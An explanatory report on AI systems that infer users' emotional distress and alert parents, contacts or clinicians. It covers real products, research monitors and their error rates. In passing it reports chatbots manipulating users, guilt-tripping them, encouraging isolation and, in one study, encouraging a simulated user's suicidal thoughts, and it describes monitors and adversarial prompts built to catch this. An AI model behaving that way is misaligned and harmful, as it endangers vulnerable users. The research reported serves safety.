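# Who Oversees Protective AI That Reads Users' Emotional States

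## What is a protective monitoring agent, and who are the people around it?

A protective monitoring agent, or monitor for short, is software that infers a person's emotional state and acts on it for the stated purpose of keeping that person safe. Some monitors work inside a chatbot and soften its replies when a user seems distressed. Others send a message to a parent, a school, a friend or the emergency services. Estimating how someone feels from text, voice, face, body signals or behaviour is called affect inference. Advertisers and call centres also have uses for it, so a system counts as protective largely because of the purpose its makers give for it. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because the purpose can change while the software stays the same.

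### One alert, step by step

In a hypothetical case, Lena, who is 15, does her homework with a general-purpose chatbot. Her father has linked his account to hers, so the company behind the chatbot can contact him if something looks badly wrong. Late one evening, she types that she is worn out and that nobody would notice if she stopped turning up.

Those lines are the signal, the input to the process. In another product, the signal might be a tone of voice, a heart rate from a watch, or a run of searches. In the next step, affect inference, a model turns the lines into an estimate, such as a score of 0.72 out of 1 for acute distress. Unlike a thermometer reading, which measures something in the patient, this score is closer to a guess about how much Lena's words resemble those of people in distress.

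The company has set the threshold, the score or rule above which the monitor acts, at 0.70. If it had been 0.75, nothing more would have happened that night and nobody would have known.

A person or a program then has to decide what to do about a score above the threshold. In Lena's case, a reviewer at the company reads the flagged lines and a little of the surrounding text, then decides whether to tell her father. Real companies describe a similar stage. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, Meta promises that people will review every chat its AI flags before a parent hears anything. According to CTV News' *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teen safety*, a small team of specialists does the same job at OpenAI.

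Lena's father then gets a notification that his daughter may be in distress, and the chatbot, which has already become gentler, offers her a helpline number. Finally, the company stores a record of the score, the flagged lines, the reviewer's note and the time of the alert.

Suppose Lena was drafting a monologue for her drama class. Every step worked as intended, but the result is still wrong. She and her father may laugh about it ten minutes later, or he may take her phone away for a month. Either way, the record of a distress alert stays on her account until somebody removes it.

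### Who is involved, and who has a say

Lena is the monitored person, whose emotional state the software infers. The company is the operator, which runs the monitor and sets its rules. Her father is the recipient, who learns the result. In other cases the recipient could be a school, a clinician, a trusted contact or a police force. There could also be an outside overseer, someone who can examine the monitor without answering to the operator, such as a regulator, a court or an independent researcher. Lena's evening involves no outside overseer, and none of the six steps requires one.

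Lena has little say in the monitoring. The operator chose the signals and the threshold, and her father agreed to receive alerts. She may not have installed the monitor or agreed to it, and she may first learn that it exists when her father knocks on her door.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. A person in acute danger may refuse help that they would later be glad of. Children cannot consent to everything themselves. If an operator published its exact threshold, users could word their messages to avoid triggering it. But the arrangement makes monitoring less accurate as well as less fair, because the monitored person often knows what everyone else is trying to guess. Asking Lena "is this for something?" would have settled the question about the monologue.

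Existing products differ in how much control they leave to the person being monitored. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, teenagers could switch them off, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted, but parents chose whether to receive distress alerts. Adults have more control with the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which lets them nominate the friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify. OpenAI's automated systems and reviewers still determine when a notification goes out.

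### Four kinds of monitor

The least visible kind is a supervisor inside a chatbot conversation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmoAgent*, built a research version called EmoGuard, which sits between a user and a chatbot that plays a fictional character. After every three turns of dialogue, EmoGuard analyses the user's state and advises the character on how to continue. The user sees only the character's replies. Steering means changing what a user sees or hears because of an inferred emotional state. It can be done openly, for example by showing a helpline number with a line explaining why it has appeared. Steering is called covert influence when the user does not know about it and cannot readily discover it. A supervisor like EmoGuard could easily produce covert influence if the operator told users nothing.

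Some platforms send alerts about the person they monitor to another person, the recipient. Lena's chatbot does this, and Meta sends alerts to parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. The operator is typically a large company that has never met the monitored person or the recipient and knows almost nothing about their relationship.

School monitors watch a whole population at once. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer, 2024) describes software that runs in the background on school-issued devices and accounts and flags activity that may point to a risk of self-harm. Companies such as Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly supply it, and schools use it on millions of American students. According to the paper, many parents do not know the software exists, and students who suspect some monitoring probably have a limited idea of how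 it works. The operator's role can be split here between the vendor, which supplies the software, and the school, which decides what to do about an alert.

The remaining kind is an app that a family member installs, usually a parent on a child's phone. The recipient is also the customer, and the person with the strongest interest in limiting the app did not buy it. Such apps are often dual-use, meaning they are made for a legitimate purpose but can also be used to spy on or control someone. A jealous husband can put the same app on his wife's phone that a mother puts on her nine-year-old's tablet. Software that lets one person secretly watch another through that person's device is called stalkerware, and whether an app counts as stalkerware can depend as much on how someone uses it as on its code. Official app stores impose some rules on what monitoring apps may do, but those rules don't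 cover sideloaded apps, which people install from outside the stores.

These kinds overlap in practice. For example, Meta's chatbot points a teenager to a crisis helpline within the conversation and may also trigger an alert to a parent.

### Why these systems spread

Schools turned to monitoring software partly because they lacked staff. Paige and colleagues connect its growth to a shortage of counsellors, psychologists and social workers at a time when suicide had become the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14. Chatbot companies turned to monitoring after teenagers began telling chatbots things they might once have told a friend or a diary, and after deaths and lawsuits. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI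 companions.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. He had spent a lot of time in intimate conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, so the settlement does not establish what part, if any, the chatbot played in his death.

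Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that the chatbot did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

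In both accounts, the software responded to signs of distress, or at least registered them. Of the six steps, the two sides disagree about the action. OpenAI points to messages addressed to the boy himself, while his parents say the company should have stopped the conversation. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that a Lebanese family whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026 goes further in its own suit, which includes the charge that ChatGPT did not alert the emergency services.

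About a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would soon notify parents when its system detected a teenager in acute distress, and the parental controls arrived on 29 September 2025. The lawsuit doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* states that the company had begun work on family features earlier in the year. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March, though that was five months after Garcia sued. The legal pressure has continued since. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI in early 2026. By December the group had grown to 33. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*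 (2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October.

### How much an alert tells the recipient

A company that faces lawsuits over missed warnings has an obvious reason to set its threshold low. Working out how that affects everyone else takes some arithmetic.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. When Lena's father gets an alert, he wants a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of the monitor's alerts that concern a real case.

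Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 students, of whom 20 are in real danger. Suppose also that its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%. (All of these figures are made up for the sake of the sum.)

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of 65 alerts, 16 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of about 25%. Three in four alerts are false, even though the monitor's two other figures look respectable, because the harmless group is so much bigger: 5% of 980 students is more than 80% of 20. If only 5 of the 1,000 students were in danger, the same monitor would catch 4 of them and raise about 50 false alerts, and its positive predictive value would fall to around 7%. So a vendor cannot honestly quote a positive predictive value for its software without saying whom the software was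 monitoring.

If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 90%, the monitor finds 19 of the 20 students in danger instead of 16, but it also raises 98 false alerts instead of 49. Whether finding three more students is worth 49 more false alerts depends on what happens after a false alert, which these figures don't measure. It may lead to an awkward conversation if the parent is calm, but it could do much more harm if the parent is violent or police officers come to the door. Meta has been fairly open about its own choice. It will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts that some of these alerts will have no real cause.

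The table makes real monitors look better than they are because it counts only one verdict per student. A monitor that scores every conversation has hundreds of chances to raise a false alert about a harmless student. The table also assumes we know which 20 students were in danger, which is very hard to establish in practice, especially for those who never triggered an alert.

### Four questions inside "oversight"

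Nearly everyone involved can claim to provide oversight. The father oversees Lena, the reviewer oversees the software, and a regulator might oversee the company. A promise of "human oversight" could refer to any of these, so it helps to distinguish them.

In Lena's case, the operator alone set the threshold for alerts. Her father could accept or decline alerts, but he could not ask for fewer, more reliable ones. A school, a panel of clinicians or a legislature could in principle help set the threshold, and each would weigh a missed crisis against a false alarm differently.

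On the night itself, the reviewer and the father see the result. Later, who sees it depends on what is stored and who can access it. Mission creep is the spread of a monitor to purposes, recipients or people beyond those it was introduced for, and a store of old distress alerts makes this more likely. The operator can also change, so another company may end up in charge of what users wrote. Character.AI, for example, announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

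An audit is an examination of a monitor against stated criteria by someone outside the team that runs it. The reviewer who read Lena's lines was not conducting an audit. A reviewer who sees only flagged chats can dismiss some of the 49 false alerts in the table but won't find the 4 students the monitor missed. Finding them requires reading unflagged conversations, which are private and overwhelmingly belong to people who were never in danger.

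To get a mistaken record corrected, Lena would need to know that it exists and find someone at the company with the power to change it. Her father can apologise for the confiscated phone, but he cannot edit the company's files. A missed crisis is harder to put right, because nobody is notified when an alert fails to go out. A relative may be the first to discover it, while reading the chat history afterwards, when the main recourse left is a lawsuit.

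## How does such an agent read distress and change a conversation?

When Lena's score crossed the threshold, her chatbot became gentler. Companies publish little about how they produce that kind of change, so the clearest accounts come from research prototypes, including two from 2025. EmoGuard, the supervisor that Qiu and colleagues built, analyses the user's state and advises the chatbot. SHIELD instead checks the chatbot's replies and warns the user.

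### EmoGuard: advice for the character

EmoGuard checks the chat every three turns, using three of its four modules to analyse it. The Emotion Watcher looks for distress, frustration or struggle in the user's messages, so it does most of the affect inference. The Thought Refiner looks for distorted reasoning, such as a contradiction or a sweeping conclusion from one bad day. The Dialog Guide suggests how the character could respond to the user's concerns and keep the conversation constructive. The fourth module, the Manager, merges the other modules' output into short advice that suits the character's personality and passes it to the chatbot.

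Lena's monitor acted only after a score passed 0.70, but EmoGuard advises the character at every check, even if the user is cheerful. Steering is therefore routine in this design, which matters for the question of covert influence. The changes can be subtle. In the example that Qiu and colleagues print, a domineering chief executive named Alex Volkov gives a harsh, dismissive reply without EmoGuard. With EmoGuard, his reply keeps the same manner but leaves out the harmful phrasing.

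The system also updates the modules' instructions over time. After a full round of test conversations, it picks out those in which the user's depression score rose by three points or more. A large language model (LLM) in the role of a psychologist reads these conversations and lists possible causes of the increase, which the system adds to the modules' instructions.

### EmoGuard's test on simulated patients

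Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard with EmoEval, a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o simulates the users. Each simulated patient follows a cognitive model, a structured description of a person's beliefs and habits of thought that clinical psychologists helped prepare. The patients talked to popular characters on Character.AI in two of the site's dialogue styles, "Meow" and "Roar". For each pairing of character and style, three patients each held eight ten-round conversations, 24 in total. This was a stress test rather than a sample of ordinary chat, because another program changed the subject when a topic ran out and steered the conversation towards sensitive subjects.

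Before and after each conversation, the simulated patient filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27. Qiu and colleagues counted a rise of five points or more as clinically significant worsening. They then tried EmoGuard on two pairings of character and style that had looked risky. The share of conversations with significant worsening fell from 9.4% to 0% for Alex Volkov in the Roar style, and from 4.2% to 0% for Possessive Demon in the Meow style.

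Elsewhere, Qiu and colleagues give different starting figures for the same two pairings without the guard, 29.2% and 8.3%, and they do not reconcile the two sets. Alex Volkov's unguarded rate was 29.2% in one run and 9.4% in another, a difference about twice the improvement credited to EmoGuard. The runs were presumably different sizes, because 29.2% and 8.3% match seven and two conversations out of 24, but no whole number out of 24 gives 9.4%. The Possessive Demon result may reflect a single conversation, since one out of 24 is 4.2%. Qiu and colleagues also chose these pairings because they had scored badly, and pairings chosen that way tend to do better the next time anyway.

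No real people took part. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, but GPT-4o answered it right after a ten-round chat, with the transcript as a key input. The result is closer to a language model's prediction of how a patient would feel than to a measurement of anyone's mood. The same simulator provided both the feedback used to train EmoGuard and the scores used to evaluate it. The experiment shows that a supervisor can soften a character without breaking the fiction. It provides very little evidence about whether a depressed user would be better off, and Qiu and colleagues call for real-world validation.

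### SHIELD: a warning for the user

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, took the companion's behaviour as their target. SHIELD is an ordinary LLM with a special system prompt, meaning a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. It gets the user's message together with the companion's reply and checks them for five kinds of trouble:

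- emotional over-attachment, as when the companion claims real feelings or presents itself as irreplaceable
- violations of consent and boundaries
- unethical roleplay, such as simulated abuse
- manipulative engagement, such as guilt-tripping a user who wants to leave
- encouragement of social isolation

If SHIELD finds nothing, it returns a fixed code and the conversation continues. Otherwise it writes a warning that the user sees in the chat. The warning also steers the conversation, but the user can read it and disagree.

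For the test, the team used LLMs to write 100 prompts, 90 spread across the five dimensions and 10 plain technical questions. Five chatbots answered each prompt, leaving 498 conversations after two technical failures. One senior author with experience as a psychotherapist labelled them all and judged 64 (12.9%) concerning.

SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 concerning conversations (a sensitivity of 59.4%) and missed 26, or 5.2% of all conversations in the test set. It also flagged 22 of the 433 harmless ones (a specificity of 94.9%). Of its 60 warnings, 38 were right, a positive predictive value of 63.3% in a test set where about one in eight conversations was concerning.

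The fall in concerning replies from 12.9% to 5.2% is based on counting a reply as dealt with once SHIELD has flagged it. No one read the warnings during the test, so it cannot show whether a lonely user would heed one, or find it patronising and switch SHIELD off.

Every test conversation also consisted of one synthetic prompt and one reply, although the behaviours that SHIELD looks for usually build up over weeks. Later evidence suggests that this matters. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to test six widely used models in more than 7,400 conversations. The models received the same signs of distress either all at once or scattered through ordinary talk. Even Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, which had comparatively small gaps, met the standards less often when the signs were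 scattered (59–87% of conversations) than when they were concentrated (68–97%). Peart tested chatbots, not supervisors, but a supervisor that sees one exchange at a time has even less information.

### Who sets the balance between misses and false alarms

Ben-Zion and colleagues ran the same conversations through three versions of SHIELD's instructions, which differed only in how much they explained.

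| What the instructions contained | Concerning conversations flagged (of 64) | Harmless conversations flagged (of 433) |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of each risk | 38 | 22 |
| A few keywords for each risk | 30 | 14 |
| Only the names of the risks | 19 | 11 |

(The specificity that the paper prints for the keyword version, 46.9%, looks like a typesetting slip. The counts above follow from its other figures.)

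Adding keywords to the bare names caught 11 more concerning conversations but caused 3 more false interventions. Adding full definitions caught another 8 and caused another 8 false interventions. Whoever edits the prompt decides whether that last step is worth taking, which is a judgement about people. In a commercial product, that would normally be the operator, who could halve the monitor's sensitivity by deleting a few lines of text without users noticing.

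Sensitivity also depends on which model acts as the supervisor. It was 45.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, while Llama Guard 4, a model built for content moderation, flagged nothing.

One remedy is to let clinicians decide. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried this with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, who settled four rules for a chatbot's replies. For example, a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource, and no reply may give a dose for a medication it names. An LLM answers fifteen factual questions about the message and the reply, and a text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains the US emergency or crisis number. Fixed rules then use the sixteen answers to decide whether to let the reply through, add a referral to a professional, or replace the reply with a fallback message. Anyone can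 trace that decision back to the rule and the facts behind it, which is impossible with only a score such as 0.72.

The clinicians had only partial control over how often the system blocked replies. When the team revised the system to include the clinicians' latest decisions, the share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% on 500 borderline prompts that most automated filters classify as harmless. The new rules account for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocked replies. The rest came from the technical team's new wording of the factual questions.

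If the LLM's output leaves it unclear whether someone is in crisis, the system assumes that they are. The developers set this default themselves. They later showed the two clinicians its drawbacks, and both chose to keep it. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence either way on whether it catches crises that a milder default would miss. The system's rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1%, compared with 28.4% for an LLM that simply applied the same rules to the replies.

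### Successors, including two with real users

The system most similar to EmoGuard comes from the health company Sword Health. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small classifier checks each user message in light of the earlier ones and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. If it flags a message, a slower reasoning model, the "pass-gate", tries to distinguish present danger from metaphor, exaggeration and talk about the past. The system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow only if the pass-gate confirms the risk. A good response under the protocol includes crisis resources and questions to the user, whereas Lena's monitor never asked her anything.

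The test was more convincing than EmoGuard's because it used human raters. Five psychologists rated 662 conversations without knowing which ones had the safety layer. The system had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% against their labels. The estimated probability that the chatbot escalated properly rose from 28.3% to 87.5% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and from 62.9% to 88.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5-chat. However, an LLM again played the patients, and three quarters of the conversations involved real risk, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

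Two other companies have reported on monitors in live use. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching chatbot that clients of the US company Grow Therapy use between therapy sessions. It handled 352,649 conversations in ten months. One LLM drafts the chatbot's reply to each message while another checks the message for signs of danger. At lower levels of concern, the chatbot checks in with the client, for instance by asking someone who mentions a conflict with their partner whether they feel safe at home. At higher levels, the system pauses the chat, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the chat may resume.

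Clinicians who reviewed a subset of these conversations found that the monitor was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and breaking off their chats. The company adjusted the thresholds. According to Scult and colleagues, unnecessary interruptions then fell and the monitor still detected genuine concerns, but they publish no sensitivity or specificity figures, so others can't check this. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it.

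*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the authors work. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages without access to the chatbot's replies. When it confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app displays a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot's output is monitored more closely for up to five turns.

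To find out what the classifier missed, the auditors had an LLM assess each conversation four times. Clinicians reviewed conversations that the LLM had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. In 77, the chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own. In the other 3, the user received none. One user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot responded with crisis resources.

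The search for misses depended on the judge, so clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations picked at random. They found six real cases, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all of them. The judge had flagged those six and five harmless conversations. Six cases are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity, for example, runs from 54% to 100%. The study measured only whether crisis information appeared, not what the user did next, and it included only users who had agreed to share their data for research.

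Staffing also affected the audit's threshold. In September 2025, one flag in four runs sent a conversation to the clinicians. By December it took three, because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Stamatis and colleagues checked the September conversations with one or two flags and found no case in which the user had gone without crisis resources, so the change may well have been harmless.

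### Watching the user or watching the chatbot

Most of these systems estimate something about the user, but SHIELD mainly judges the companion. Grow Therapy does both, using another LLM to score every conversation for faults in the coach. Clinicians noticed that the coach kept siding with clients in their quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to how much past conversation the coach could draw on, and reduced that amount.

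Monitoring the chatbot's replies is easier than monitoring the user's emotions. A second reader can check whether a reply tries to make someone feel guilty for logging off, but as the monologue showed, Lena's text doesn't reveal whether she is in despair. A false alarm about a reply gives the user an unnecessary warning, while a false alarm about Lena leaves a distress record on her account.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to detect emotional overreliance in chats donated by users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika. They first removed 41 transcripts by hand because these consisted purely of roleplay, which need not reflect the user's own feelings. A system that monitors live chats has no researcher to screen out roleplay in this way.

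Of the remaining 114 conversations, from 110 adults, 63.2% contained at least one sign of overreliance, such as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion or deferring to it on emotional matters. Observable harm appeared in only 10.5%. A monitor that acted on any single sign would therefore interrupt most of these people, usually without good cause. Nguyen and colleagues argue for responding to recurring patterns instead, but a monitor can recognise such patterns only if it keeps a longer history of the user's emotional life. Open models met the study's standard for detecting 12 of the 14 behaviours but missed the two rarest completely.

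Judging the chatbot is easier in principle, but current models are uneven at it. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, had 20 LLMs classify 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The false-positive rate on harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90% across models. For every model, more than a fifth of the conversations it labeled as manipulation were mislabeled. Error rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because the dataset includes only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged as unsafe, so even its harmless examples were hard to classify.

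The two approaches also miss different problems. A monitor that watches only the chatbot won't flag a user in danger if the chatbot's replies are faultless, and one that looks for distress may miss an AI companion talking a contented user out of seeing friends. Some rules require both kinds of information. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, the ban on medication doses applies whatever the user feels, but the rule about crisis resources depends on an estimate of how severe the user's distress is.

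*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a chatbot through its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state as it writes, rather than through its text. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as they behaved normally. Subtracting the average role-playing state from the average normal state gives a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual helpful persona. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to that persona, while therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI pulled them away. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

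The intervention, activation capping, takes place inside the model:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the internal state at one layer of the model, *v* is the axis (as a vector of length one), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2*v* to move the position back to 5. On 1,100 prompts designed to push models into harmful personas, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The test included no real users and no conversations with people in distress.

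This method doesn't need to estimate how the user feels, but its readings still contain information about the user. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, and that emotionally vulnerable disclosures were among the messages that moved it furthest. An operator that stored those readings would also be storing clues about which users had confided in the chatbot, and when.

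## Who is told when a chatbot company detects distress?

The monitors described so far mostly act inside the conversation, where the user is often the only person who sees the result. OpenAI and Meta also alert people outside the conversation, and Google seems to be preparing to do so. Anthropic shows the user a helpline and does not mention alerting anyone else.

### Alerts to a parent

ChatGPT can alert a parent only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. Either of them can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, distress alerts are then on by default, although it may take a few hours before the company can send any.

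If OpenAI's system detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case. If they see a serious concern, the parent gets an email, text or push notification that briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, lists sources of support. The message contains none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't give parents the transcript if they ask for it.

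In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), OpenAI extended the alerts to eating disorders. Reviewers now also have to judge, for example, whether a series of questions about calories points to a health problem or a biology assignment. These alerts cover ordinary chats but not Work or Codex, two other parts of the product. OpenAI also tells parents if it closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

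A teenager knows about the link because she agreed to it, but OpenAI does not state whether it tells her when it sends an alert. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does it. Lena could stop the alerts tonight, but her father would find out.

Meta's alerts, which began in July 2026, go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. A dedicated AI system looks for chats with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, in which a teenager refers to self-harm, even subtly. Meta promises that a person will review every flagged chat while it is still improving its detection, so the review may not be permanent. The alert comes with expert advice on how to start a conversation with the teenager. Meta does not specify how much the parent learns about the chat, or whether the teenager is told about the alert.

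Meta started the alerts in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta was already alerting parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. By October, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the feature as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

Human review may remove fewer false alarms than it seems to. Under Meta's rule for ambiguous cases, a reviewer would probably send the alert about Lena, because nothing in her two lines shows that they belong to a monologue.

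Google had no alerts of this kind in early November 2026, although it filters what its chatbot Gemini can show to minors. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) report in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that they found text in the code of the Google app for Android for a banner telling a child that a parent will hear about chats related to self-harm. They did not find the parent's half, and Google may never release the feature.

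### An adult names the contact

Some adults hide their distress from everyone around them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that accusations against chatbot companies increasingly involve adults too.

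OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026 for users aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea). It works in four steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.
2. If the automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
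3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason for it and a request to check in. The message includes no chat details or transcript.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that if the user has not received the warning in step 2, the company will not send the conversation for human review under this feature or notify the contact. This lets users check on the monitoring system from their own screens. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes anything similar for teenagers.

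OpenAI's description of the trigger has become narrower. The May announcement referred to self-harm, while the later help page refers to suicide. OpenAI does not explain whether it changed the threshold or only the wording.

Users can remove or replace their contact at any time. Contacts can also withdraw, but OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that a request made through the support team may take up to a week to take effect. The feature is unavailable in shared workspaces, such as employer or university accounts.

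### A banner for the user

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, so it has no parents to alert. A detection system separate from the chatbot scans conversations and displays a banner with helplines when it finds signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Anthropic designed the system to respond to fiction on these themes and to people asking how to help someone else as well, so Lena's monologue would bring up a banner whether or not the system recognised it as a script.

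The user can dismiss the banner for about two hours. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* promises that the company does not send conversations to the helplines, or to Koko, a nonprofit whose safety-planning tool the banner may offer. Anthropic would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone who could use it. OpenAI and Meta give much the same reason for their alerts, but a mistaken banner does far less harm than a mistaken alert because nobody else is told. The drawback is that people in crisis have to contact the helpline themselves.

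Anthropic also has internal procedures for concerns that reach it by other routes, such as a report from another user. Its published protocol does not specify whom the company might contact in those cases.

A new operator is about to take over these decisions at Character.AI. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bankruptcy auction for the platform in December with a bid of over $32 million. The chief executive, Colin Adams, described the new owners as committed to the platform's safety standards. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that the buyer had also sought users' accounts and chat logs. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale.

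### Where clinicians come in

A parent or friend may not know how to respond to an alert, so there is a case for sending it to a professional. Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot notifies the client's therapist. A project at Georgia Tech and Children's Healthcare of Atlanta gives clinicians a smaller role. It monitors social media rather than chatbot conversations, and its participants are 13- to 17-year-old outpatients who have previously been to an emergency department with severe mental health problems.

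John Constantino, the hospital's chief of behavioral and mental health, described the planned alerts in Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI-driven social media monitoring tool aims to identify teen mental health decline* (2026). If the risk of harm seems less than imminent, only the teenager gets a message, which might suggest a pause or another way of looking at an upsetting post. If there are signs that the teenager may harm themselves or someone else, the parents get an alert with advice on arranging an assessment. If the teenager expresses an overt risk of harm and the parents cannot be reached or respond, the AI agent alerts emergency responders. Constantino mentions no human review before the agent contacts them.

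Clinicians do not receive these alerts automatically, but teenagers and their parents can choose to share them with a paediatrician, who might then use them in treatment. As is usual in adolescent psychiatry, the researchers tell participating families in advance that nothing will go to parents or the authorities unless it suggests a possible imminent risk of harm.

The choice of participants should make the alerts more reliable. In the invented school example, about a quarter of the alerts were right. If 200 out of 1,000 former emergency patients were in danger, the same monitor would raise 160 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 80% would be right. Constantino wants a safeguard for all young smartphone users, but at that scale the share would fall back towards a quarter. His collaborator Munmun De Choudhury, a professor at Georgia Tech, says any wider use would need careful validation.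 She also sits on OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and has publicly praised Trusted Contact.

The table compares the systems. "Not stated" means that the operator's description leaves the point open.

| System | Trigger | Human review | Who is told | What they learn | Does the monitored person know? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, teenagers | Self-harm or disordered eating | Yes | Linked parent or guardian | Type of concern, no transcript | Knows of the link; notice of each alert not stated | Parent or teenager; the parent hears if the teenager unlinks |
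| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Suicide | Yes, target under one hour | One adult the user picks | That suicide came up, no transcript | Yes, warned before review | User or contact |
| Meta AI, teenagers | Suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous cases | Yes, every flagged chat for now | Parent who supervises the account | That the teenager may be at risk, plus advice | Not stated | Not stated |
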